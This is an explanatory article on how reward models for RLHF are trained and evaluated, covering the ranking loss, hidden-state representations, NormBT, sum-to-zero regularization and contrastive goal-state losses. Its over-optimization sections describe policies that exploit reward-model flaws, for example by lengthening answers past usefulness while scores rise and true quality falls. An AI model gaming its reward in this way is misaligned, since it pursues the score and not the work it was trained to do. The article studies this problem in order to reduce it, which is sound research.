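# Training better internal representations in reward models, and whether they lead to better language-model policies

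## Reward models and their hidden representations

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model is a language model with a new final layer. For each answer, it computes a long vector of numbers, called the hidden state or representation, and the final layer turns that vector into a single score. Several research groups have tried to improve the vector directly, using training objectives that act on it as well as on the score. The reasons for doing this, and the difficulty of judging whether it works, both follow from how the score is computed and used.

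### From preference pairs to a trained policy

The best-known account of the whole procedure is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how the language model GPT-3 was turned into InstructGPT. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate good answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Hired labellers then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each containing a preferred and a dispreferred response to the same prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs, then trained the fine-tuned model (the "policy", in reinforcement learning terms) to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Labellers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original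 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

For the last step Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores the whole of it, and PPO adjusts the policy in small steps so that responses with high scores become more probable. The quantity that PPO maximizes also contains a penalty:

reward = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

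Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π the policy and π₀ the model it started from. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy exploring, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

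Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use the reward model and leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This also moves the distribution of responses away from the starting model, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Researchers often test reward models this way because it takes far less compute than a PPO run.

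### The score and the ranking loss

A language model of the usual kind computes a vector at every token of its input, and each vector can draw only on the tokens up to that point. The vector at the last token is therefore the only one that can take in the entire response. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, write the score as a linear function of this vector in the last layer:

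r(x, y) = h(x, y) · w

The hidden state h and the reward head, a weight vector w, each have d numbers. Ouyang and colleagues built a reward model by removing the layer that normally converts the hidden state into next-token predictions and having the model output a single number instead. Training usually updates the head and the rest of the network together, so preference data changes both h and w.

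The standard objective is the ranking loss, also called the Bradley-Terry loss after a statistical model of paired comparisons. For a preferred response with score r₊ and a dispreferred one with score r₋ it is

loss = −log σ(r₊ − r₋), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts the score gap into a probability that a labeller would choose the first response. If the preferred response scores 2.0 and the other 0.8, the gap is 1.2, the probability is σ(1.2) = 0.77, and the loss is −log 0.77 = 0.26. The loss would be 0.69 if the model scored the two equally, and 1.46 if the gap were the same size in the wrong direction. The magnitude of the loss's slope with respect to the gap is one minus the probability of the labelled choice, so this pair affects the parameter update about three times as strongly when the model orders it wrongly (0.77) as when it orders it correctly (0.23).

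The ranking loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's output before reinforcement learning so that the labellers' own demonstrations had an average score of zero. The hidden state also affects the loss only through the gap, so two representations are equally good by this measure if some head can produce the right gaps from each of them on the training pairs.

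### Two representations with the same training loss

For example, suppose one reward model's hidden state records only whether a response is correct (1 or 0), and another's records only the response's length in hundreds of words. Each model's head multiplies the recorded number by 1.2. In the training data, the correct response always happens to be 100 words longer than the incorrect one.

| Pair | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Score gap, correctness model | Score gap, length model |
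|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pair 1 | correct, 200 words | incorrect, 100 words | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Training pair 2 | correct, 300 words | incorrect, 200 words | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| New pair | correct, 100 words | incorrect, 300 words | +1.2 | −2.4 |

Both models have 100 percent accuracy and a loss of 0.26 on the training pairs. On the new pair, the correctness model still gives the correct response a probability of 0.77, while the length model gives it 0.08. Nobody could have distinguished the models by their training scores. A new head could not fix the length model, because its hidden state contains no information about correctness.

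A reward model can still rank a pair wrongly when its hidden state contains the information needed to rank it correctly. Suppose a third model records both features, with head weights a for correctness and b for length. Its gap on each training pair is a + b, so any weights that add up to 1.2 fit the training data equally well. On the new pair its gap is a − 2b, which for weights with that sum is positive only if a exceeds 0.8. A head with weights 0.7 and 0.5 would therefore rank the new pair wrongly.

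Real preference data has the same ambiguity. Huo and colleagues give the example of a question about the function of mitochondria with two responses, one correct and brief, the other wrong and long. The reward model in their example scores the first 1.23 and the second −0.92. The ranking is right, but one cannot tell from the scores whether it rests on correctness, brevity or both. Stiennon and colleagues measured a bias towards length. They asked people to make small edits that improved a summary, then looked at the edits that also made it shorter. Human evaluators chose the improved version 76.4 percent of the time, while a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time.

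### Accuracy, AUROC and unfamiliar data

The usual measure of a reward model is reward accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4 percent on the labellers used for training and 69.6 percent on those held out. The labellers agreed with one another only 72.6 percent of the time, so accuracy on data of this kind has little room to rise, though a model that learned the majority view could in principle exceed the agreement between two individuals.

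Where responses are either right or wrong, researchers often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so random scoring gives 0.5. If two correct solutions score 2.0 and 0.5 and two incorrect ones score 1.0 and −1.0, the correct solution scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (Nath, Slack and colleagues, 2024) measures how well the reward separates correct from incorrect solutions, using a language model's single most likely solution to each problem in several mathematics tests. With one solution per problem, every comparison is between solutions to different problems. This is demanding because the ranking loss compares responses only within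 a prompt, which leaves the level of the scores free to vary from one prompt to the next. A model can therefore have high reward accuracy and a mediocre AUROC.

Both measures depend on where the test pairs come from. An out-of-distribution test uses prompts or responses unlike those in the training data, and is the closest practical equivalent of the new pair in the table. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and then tested them on summaries of news articles. The 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with labellers 66.5 percent of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9 percent), and the 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed with them 62.4 percent of the time. The larger model had evidently learned something about summaries that was not specific to Reddit. The test doesn't show what that was, since a preference for fuller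 summaries might carry over to news just as well as an ability to judge their accuracy.

### Over-optimization

Training a policy against a reward model tests the reward model severely on out-of-distribution answers, because the policy moves towards whatever scores well. Over-optimization occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed this by training a range of policies against an early version of their reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and having labellers compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with further optimization their quality fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

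Human labels are too expensive for mapping this effect in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled the training pairs for smaller proxy reward models, and it also measured the true quality of the answers that came from optimizing against them. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

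- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,
- d(α − β log d) for PPO,

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The first curve rises, peaks at d = α/2β and then declines. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their curves turned down later. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses leaving the region in which the proxy's cues hold. Their illustration is length: if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model infers that longer is better without limit, and the policy goes on lengthening its answers past the point of usefulness. They add that they had seen optimized policies do this in other experiments.

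More preference data postpones the decline, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only about 40 percent over that 500-fold range. For their smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not train a policy. The theory behind the law assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. In a real reward model, the representation carries such information between responses, so it remains unclear how much a better representation could gain from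 the same comparisons.

### Reward models in current training

Developers have also responded to over-optimization by using learned rewards less. A program can often check answers in mathematics and code, and a language model can write a judgement against a list of criteria for other tasks. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents an open recipe from Amazon that uses both of these methods and a scalar reward model. The recipe starts from an open base model with 106 billion parameters and applies supervised fine-tuning, then reasoning and coding stages with verifiable rewards, an instruction-following stage with a language model as judge, and three stages of training in tool use. It ends with reinforcement learning against the scalar reward model, for open-ended quality that no program can verify. Chang and colleagues put this stage last because they consider its reward the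 most open to exploitation, and placing it late shortens the time the policy trains against it.

That stage used an open 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, on 75,815 prompts, with a penalty on long responses. It trained the policy with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which rates each response against others to the same prompt. On Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark on which a language model judges open-ended answers, the win rate rose from 83.1 to 89.1 percent on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 percent on creative writing. The prompts were chosen to suit what the reward model could score reliably. It had difficulty with a more varied set, on which the reward rose slowly while the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and at following instructions. It also had difficulty with prompts that had complex constraints. One recipe cannot show how common the practice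 is, but this one does show a scalar reward model contributing substantially to a 2026 pipeline, within a narrow range of prompts.

### From representation to policy

The idea that better representations lead to better policies combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that a new training objective improves the representation, meaning that the hidden state gains useful information or holds it in a form the head can use. An added loss can change the hidden state, as Nath and colleagues showed by training it to resemble later states of good solutions. Whether that change is an improvement depends on what the hidden state is used for.

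A better representation may not improve the scores. The model with weights 0.7 and 0.5 represented correctness in its hidden state and still ranked the new pair wrongly. Evidence of an improvement would be higher accuracy or AUROC, preferably out of distribution, than a reward model that differs only in its training objective.

Better scores must also improve the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that accuracy on a fixed set of pairs may fail to predict whether they do. The policy's responses also soon differ from those in any fixed set.

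Adding a loss to reward-model training could improve the policy even if the hidden state encodes nothing new, because the loss might change the spread of the scores or reduce overfitting. To attribute the improvement to a better representation, an experimenter has to measure the hidden states, the scores and the resulting policies for the same set of reward models.

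## What ordinary training does to the representation

A reward model starts from a language model pretrained on a very large body of text, so its hidden state holds a great deal of information about a response before it trains on any preference pairs. The ranking loss then changes the hidden state unevenly. Some of the base model's information survives, and some preference pairs change the model far more than others.

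### What the base model brings

If the answers are short enough, researchers can score every possible answer with a reward model. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten open reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The vocabulary had about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. One developer had trained reward models on both base models with the same preference data. The Gemma version scored variants of "love" highest, and the Llama version scored variants of "freedom" highest.

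Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, quantified this observation using 263 words that human experts had sorted into agency words, which concern achieving individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships with others ("love", "friends"). The same ten reward models scored these words under 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so they can't come from one family scoring certain words highly whatever the question.

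The differences were of degree, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which statisticians conventionally call a medium effect. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens in the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while those in the Llama-based models included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. A second word list, covering five moral concerns, gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher, but only the difference for care clearly reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing.

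The difference between agency and communion already exists in the language models the reward models are built on. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts, and found the same pattern, including the reversal, in both the pretrained-only and instruction-tuned versions. They also compared pairs of models token by token, using the log of the ratio of their probabilities and giving little weight to tokens that neither model would produce. On the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with size.

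To see how much of this remains after preference training, the same researchers trained their own reward models from the two small instruction-tuned models, using identical settings and the ordinary ranking loss. On about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed early, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training without having closed. In runs on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data narrowed the gap further, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference. The choice of dataset mattered little. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma ones, and training on 100,000 pairs did not close their gap with either of the other families.

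Two public reward models from another group still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That group had added an objective that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and Christian and colleagues suggest it may also have preserved the base model's leanings. They did not train matching models without the objective, so how much of the gap it caused is still unknown.

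These experiments show that preference data of ordinary size doesn't erase what a reward model inherits from its base model. They tell us less about the hidden state, because Christian and colleagues measured only scores and token probabilities and didn't determine how the values pass from the base model to the reward model. They also trained no policies, so their view that the bias reaches the trained policy rests on which tokens score highest, and most of the answers they studied were one word long.

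### Reading the score from the hidden state or from token probabilities

What a reward model does with its inherited hidden states also depends on how it computes the score. A reward head is one common method. Another needs no new layer: a language model π assigns a probability to every response, and the change in that probability since the start of training can serve as an implicit reward,

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

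where π₀ is the starting model and β is a positive constant. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, applies the ranking loss to this quantity. An explicit reward model, with a head, and an implicit one can therefore have the same base model, the same data and the same loss. Even so, the implicit kind usually ranks unseen responses less accurately, and Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, set out to explain why.

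Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize good responses without learning to write them, contrary to one explanation that it has a harder task because it must learn both. It can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while its probability of producing a correct response grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ equals β, that factor is 2.7, so a model that found the right answer once in a million attempts would still find it fewer than three times in a million. They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start, which are hard to find but easy to check. A one-billion-parameter model trained as an implicit reward model ranked 99.3 percent of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 98.0 percent for the explicit version, but never generated a correct cycle.

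Their own explanation comes from working out what a single training step does to the score of some other response. They assume that the hidden states stay fixed and that training changes only the last layer, which is either the reward head or the matrix that converts hidden states into token probabilities. For an explicit reward model, a small step on a pair with hidden states h₊ (preferred) and h₋ (dispreferred) changes the score of another response, with hidden state h, by

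Δr = η e h · (h₊ − h₋)

Here η is the learning rate and e is the prediction error, or one minus the probability that the model gives to the labelled choice. The score rises if h is better aligned with h₊ than with h₋. The words of the response affect the change in score only through its hidden state, so a paraphrase with a similar hidden state receives a similar change.

The corresponding formula for an implicit reward model compares every token position in one response with every position in the other, and multiplies each comparison by a coefficient that depends on the two tokens. The coefficient is positive when the tokens are identical. It can be negative when they differ, most likely when each token would have been a probable choice in the other's place. When the coefficient is negative, making a preferred response more probable makes its near-synonyms less probable.

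For example, suppose a model gives one-word answers and assigns "yes" a probability of 0.4, "sure" 0.3, "no" 0.2 and "never" 0.1, and a training pair prefers "yes" to "no". The training step raises the output for "yes" and lowers the output for "no" by the same amount. Because the probabilities must still add up to one, the log-probabilities of "sure" and "never" both fall by the same amount, proportional to 0.4 − 0.2, so the model learns nothing about which of them is better. An explicit reward model computes its hidden state after processing the answer, so training it on this pair can raise the reward for "sure" along with "yes" if their hidden states are similar.

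Razin and colleagues prove this for training sets of one-token responses that both kinds of model can fit perfectly. If the hidden states are fixed, the implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 0.5 however long training lasts. The result for the explicit model depends on the maximum-margin direction, which is the direction in hidden-state space that separates the training pairs most widely. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly at least the pairs that this direction ranks correctly. The guarantee therefore depends on the representation, since it covers responses to new prompts only if the correct and incorrect ones differ along that direction.

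In practice, training also changes the hidden states, which adds terms that the analysis leaves out. Razin and colleagues therefore trained all the parameters in their experiments. In a controlled test, they used prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement, with four preferred responses that agreed and four dispreferred ones that disagreed. Averaged over four base models, explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2 percent of the time. This is far worse than guessing and fits the prediction that near-synonyms of preferred responses can lose probability.

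A larger experiment used six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained them on either UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat, or RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions, and then tested them on three kinds of data.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy, explicit (%) | Accuracy, implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | unseen examples from the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
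| General chat | the same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | unseen examples from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit models did better when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. The difference was largest after training on mathematics, when the implicit models fell to chance on solutions from another benchmark. But when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, the implicit models were ten percentage points more accurate, and Razin and colleagues have no explanation for this. After training on mathematics, neither kind did much better than guessing on chat and code, so the implicit models' small lead there means little.

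Further tests ruled out two other possible causes, since the difference remained when explicit models used the hidden states of all the tokens in a response and when implicit models left out π₀. The difference seems to come from whether the score depends on a summary of the whole response or on its individual tokens.

However, a reward head only partly protects against rewording. The explicit models trained on chat lost almost nine percentage points when the researchers paraphrased or translated the test responses, so their hidden states still carried surface features that affected the score. *reWordBench* (2025), a benchmark of transformed inputs, documents similar brittleness in reward models and tests training them to give paraphrases similar scores. This training roughly halved the accuracy loss on a difficult set of chat examples. Alignment with the resulting reward models produced outputs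 that won up to 59 percent of comparisons with those obtained from a standard reward model.

### Why some pairs count more than others

Razin and colleagues' formula for the explicit model also shows which preference pairs have the most influence on training. With a linear head w, the score gap for a pair is w · (h₊ − h₋). The slope of the ranking loss with respect to this gap is −e, and the derivative of the gap with respect to w is h₊ − h₋. By the chain rule, the gradient for the head is

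−e (h₊ − h₋)

so a step of gradient descent adds η e (h₊ − h₋) to w. The length of that step is the learning rate times the prediction error times the distance between the two hidden states.

The prediction error is a sensible thing for the size of the update to depend on, since a pair that the model ranks wrongly ought to change it more. The distance is a different matter. Take a misranked pair with an error of 0.6 whose hidden states are 0.1 apart, and a correctly ranked pair with an error of 0.1 whose hidden states are 4 apart. Leaving out the learning rate, the misranked pair changes the head by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the correctly ranked pair changes it by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The pair that the model already gets right has almost seven times the influence. (A head of length 1 could not turn a distance of 0.1 into an error as large as 0.6, so the example assumes a longer one. With length 1 the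 error would be about 0.5 and the update about 0.05, which makes little difference.)

The two pairs differ even more in how much the update changes their own scores. Adding η e (h₊ − h₋) to the head widens that pair's score gap by η e times the squared distance between h₊ and h₋, which is 0.006η for the close, misranked pair and 1.6η for the other. If only the head were learning, many steps on the close pair would barely correct its ranking.

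The ranking loss also trains the rest of the network. Its derivative is −e w with respect to the preferred hidden state and +e w with respect to the dispreferred one, so training pushes the preferred state along the direction of the head and the dispreferred state the opposite way. Because every pair in a batch produces pushes along this same line, features in other directions can change only as a side effect of changes in the shared parameters.

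Those parameters serve both responses, which is how distance comes back in. If two responses are nearly identical, a change to the network that moves one hidden state tends to move the other in the same way, and the two pushes mostly cancel. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, express this as a bound. Provided that the network's response to parameter changes varies smoothly with the hidden state, the length of the whole gradient is at most

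k · e · ‖h₊ − h₋‖

where k depends on that smoothness and on the length of the head. The bound is weaker than the result for the head, which is exact. It limits the update for close pairs, but it doesn't force the update for distant pairs to be large, and the smoothness it assumes may not hold everywhere in a real network.

Xie and colleagues therefore measured the gradients. They grouped pairs with nearly the same prediction error and found that, within each group, the gradient grew steadily with the distance between the hidden states. On RewardBench, a benchmark that sorts preference pairs into chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. This is because the two responses in a reasoning pair can be very similar. They may be two programs that are identical except for one mistake, whereas in a typical safety pair one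 response refuses a harmful request and the other complies, so they share little text.

### Correcting for distance

The correction that Xie and colleagues propose, called NormBT, multiplies each pair's ranking loss by a weight:

weight = μ / (‖h₊ − h₋‖ + ε)

The constant ε only prevents division by zero. μ is a running average of the distances in recent batches, which keeps the average weight near one as the scale of the hidden states drifts during training. The gradient does not pass through the weight, so training does not push the hidden states apart just to shrink the weight. The weight takes almost no extra compute, because the model has already produced both hidden states.

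If the average distance in the example above is 2, the misranked pair gets a weight of 20 and the correctly ranked pair a weight of 0.5. Their updates to the head become 1.2 and 0.2, the same six-to-one ratio as their prediction errors. The correction removes the effect of distance on the size of the updates, but not on how much they change the scores. The more distant, correctly ranked pair still changes its own score gap more, by 0.8η against 0.12η for the misranked pair, but the ratio has fallen from more than 250 to less than seven.

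Xie and colleagues trained reward models from two small base models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each, and compared NormBT with the ordinary ranking loss on RewardBench.

| Base model and training data | Reasoning accuracy, ordinary loss → NormBT (%) | Average accuracy, ordinary loss → NormBT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 → 80.7 | 72.3 → 73.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 → 76.9 | 75.2 → 77.0 |
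| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5 → 80.7 | 78.6 → 80.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.1 → 74.6 | 80.3 → 81.5 |

The gains in reasoning averaged a little over five percentage points, and the overall gains between one and two. Results elsewhere were mixed, and the Llama model trained on Skywork lost about two points on chat and one on safety. Among the pairs on which the two losses led to different rankings, NormBT had its clearest advantage where the hidden states were close together, as the analysis predicts. Average scores on three harder benchmarks rose from 57.9 to 59.0 percent, from 30.1 to 34.2 percent and from 50.8 to 51.3 percent. The smallest of these gains was on Preference Proxy Evaluations, which Xie and colleagues describe as the better guide to how a policy performs after training.

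NormBT's results depend on the running average and on how distance is measured. Without the running average, mean accuracy for the Gemma model trained on Unified-Feedback fell to 67.8 percent, below the 72.3 percent of the ordinary loss. Replacing the distance at the last token with a distance between averaged token vectors, or with cosine similarity, also gave results below the ordinary loss. The method also carries a risk because it gives more weight to pairs whose hidden states are close. The states may be close because the responses differ by one decisive mistake, or because the responses are equally good and the label is nearly arbitrary. Xie and colleagues argue for this weighting with well-curated preference data in mind.

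Xie and colleagues also used their reward models for best-of-n sampling on 1,000 held-out prompts, with n up to 402, and scored the chosen responses with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model. Reward models trained with NormBT chose higher-scoring responses than those trained with the ordinary loss or its common variants. The judge was trained on the full dataset from which the smaller models' training pairs were sampled, so it may have shared some of their errors. The researchers did not train a policy or test whether the hidden states held more information. Changing how much each pair counts could improve the ranking by giving the head better weights, while leaving the information in the representation much the same.

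### The spread of hidden-state lengths

The ranking loss can also fall without the model learning anything new about the responses. For any pair the model ranks correctly, doubling the length of both hidden states doubles the score gap. A gap of 1.2 becomes 2.4, and the loss drops from 0.26 to 0.09. The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing hidden states outwards along the head's direction even when every pair is in the right order.

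Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that this outward push is harmful. A score is the length of the head times the length of the hidden state times the cosine of the angle between them. Under the usual random initialization, the head starts with a length of about 1. While it stays near that length, a score of 9 requires a hidden state with a length of at least about 9, so extreme scores require unusually long hidden states. Hong and colleagues identify excessive spread in hidden-state lengths as the main source of over-optimization in reward models.

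Hong and colleagues say a reward model over-optimizes when its accuracy improves on data like its training set and deteriorates on unfamiliar data. Gao and colleagues used the term for a policy's true quality falling while its reward rises. In Hong and colleagues' tests, data can be unfamiliar because the prompts are new or because the responses come from language models that did not contribute to the training set. They test all four combinations of familiar or new prompts with familiar or new response models. As in Gao and colleagues' design, a large reward model supplies the true preferences.

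Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds a penalty that pulls the sum of the scores in a batch towards zero. Shifting all the scores by the same amount doesn't change the ranking loss, which depends only on the gaps between them. Scores of 9 and 1 therefore give the same ranking loss as scores of 4 and −4, but the second pair sums to zero. With a head of length 1, it also needs hidden states only 4 long instead of 9. The penalty has no effect on extreme scores that balance each other, such as 10 and −10, so it limits the spread of hidden-state lengths only indirectly and incompletely.

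Hong and colleagues report that the penalty improved on the plain ranking loss in all four tests. With 8-billion-parameter reward models and high-quality data, it added more than 5 percent on RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle differences between responses. They also trained policies with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each response with the average of the others sampled for the same prompt. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers, the win rate rose by 7 percent while the answers became 40 percent shorter. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so a higher win rate with much shorter ones is more persuasive.

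This is direct evidence that changing reward-model training can improve a policy, but weaker evidence that the hidden states caused the improvement. The penalty acts on the scores, and less extreme scores alone could have helped the policy.

Xie and colleagues tested the same penalty on their Gemma model and found no benefit on RewardBench. Average accuracy was 72.2 percent with the penalty and 72.3 percent without it, and accuracy on reasoning fell by one point. They used a smaller model and a different benchmark, so the result does not contradict the gains at 8 billion parameters. They also tried layer normalization, which acts on the spread much more directly because it rescales each hidden state to a similar length before the head reads it. Average accuracy was still 72.3 percent, so uneven lengths did not limit the reward model, at least in that setting.

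## Contrastive training towards goal states

NormBT changes how much each preference pair counts, and the sum-to-zero penalty acts on the scores, but neither specifies how the hidden states of good and bad responses should relate. Nath and colleagues at Scale AI added a loss that does. It trains the hidden state at one token of a good response to point in the same direction as the hidden states later in that response, and away from those of a bad response to the same prompt. The later state serves as a goal, and the aim is for the reward model to represent, at every token, how likely the response is to end well.

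### The procedure

Contrastive learning trains a network on pairs of inputs. It makes the representations in "positive" pairs more similar and those in "negative" pairs less similar. Nath and colleagues build both kinds of pair out of ordinary preference data, so their method needs no extra labels. For each preference pair, training does the following:

1. Run both responses through the reward model and keep the last-layer hidden state at every token.
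2. Pick two tokens at random from the preferred response. The hidden states at the earlier token (the source) and the later token (the goal) form the positive pair.
3. Pick one token at random from the preferred response and one from the dispreferred response. Their hidden states form the negative pair.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of each pair, c₊ and c₋. It is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.
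5. Add a contrastive term to the ranking loss, with a weight λ:

total loss = ranking loss + λ [−log σ(c₊) − log(1 − σ(c₋))]

If c₊ is 0.6 and c₋ is 0.2, the two parts of the bracket are 0.44 and 0.80. With λ = 0.5, the contrastive term adds 0.62 to the ranking loss. Nath and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for λ and chose 0.5 because it gave the most stable training.

Nath and colleagues print the bracket without its minus signs, as a log-likelihood, which is a quantity to maximize. Adding it to a loss as printed would train the network to pull good and bad responses together, the reverse of what they describe. Their released code presumably has the signs right, given the results, but anyone implementing the method from the printed equations would need to restore the minus signs.

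The loss also can't get close to zero. A cosine can't exceed 1, so −log σ(c₊) can't fall below −log σ(1) = 0.31, and the negative pair's part has the same minimum at c₋ = −1. The unweighted contrastive loss will therefore level off above 0.63 even in a successful run. Many contrastive losses avoid this by dividing the cosine by a small constant called the temperature, but Nath and colleagues' formula doesn't include one. A temperature of 0.1 would stretch the range to between −10 and 10, and each part could then fall almost to zero.

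Because the cosine depends only on direction, the network has to change the direction of its hidden states to reduce the contrastive term. Making them longer can reduce the ranking loss but doesn't affect this term.

The method samples tokens crudely. If two solutions share nine correct steps and differ only in the tenth, most of the negative pairs they supply consist of two correct steps. If the solutions open with the same words, the hidden states at those words are identical, and training cannot push them apart. The method relies on averages over many pairs, in which a step that is common in correct solutions and rare in incorrect ones will appear in positive pairs more often than as the dispreferred half of a negative pair.

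### Whether the similarity is a Q-value

Nath and colleagues describe the cosine similarity as an approximate Q-value. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the future reward expected from taking a given action in a given state. For text, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The claim rests on a theorem by Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They worked on simulated robots and mazes, where the agent has to reach a given goal state.

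Eysenbach and colleagues define the reward as the probability of reaching the goal at the next step. The Q-value is then the probability of being at the goal at some future time, with nearer times counting for more. Their positive pairs consist of a state and action, s, and a state g that the agent reached later. Their negative pairs join s to a future state from a randomly chosen part of the data. A network that learns to tell the two kinds of pair apart as well as possible gives each pair the score

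f(s, g) = log [p(g | s) / p(g)]

where p(g | s) is the probability of reaching g after s, and p(g) is how common g is in general. The numerator is the Q-value. For a fixed goal the denominator is the same whatever the agent does, so choosing the action with the highest f is the same as choosing the one with the highest Q-value. On most of the tasks they tried, agents that chose actions this way succeeded more often than agents trained with earlier methods.

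One reason the theorem doesn't carry over to the reward model is that the reward model's score is a cosine, which must lie between −1 and 1. Eysenbach and colleagues compute f as an inner product, which can take any value. If an action makes the goal nine times as likely as usual, f should be log 9 = 2.2, and if it makes the goal three times as likely, f should be log 3 = 1.1. The best cosine score is 1 in both cases. The bound also restricts σ(c), the estimated probability that a pair is positive, to between 27 and 73 percent.

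The choice of negatives matters more. Nath and colleagues take them from a dispreferred response to the same prompt, so the denominator becomes the frequency of the goal state g in bad responses. Suppose a partial solution occurs in 90 of 1,000 correct solutions to a problem and in 10 of 1,000 incorrect ones. It is nine times as common in correct solutions, so when it is the goal, the loss rewards a high similarity between it and other states from correct solutions. The estimate is therefore closer to the odds that a state belongs to a good response than to the probability of reaching one state from another.

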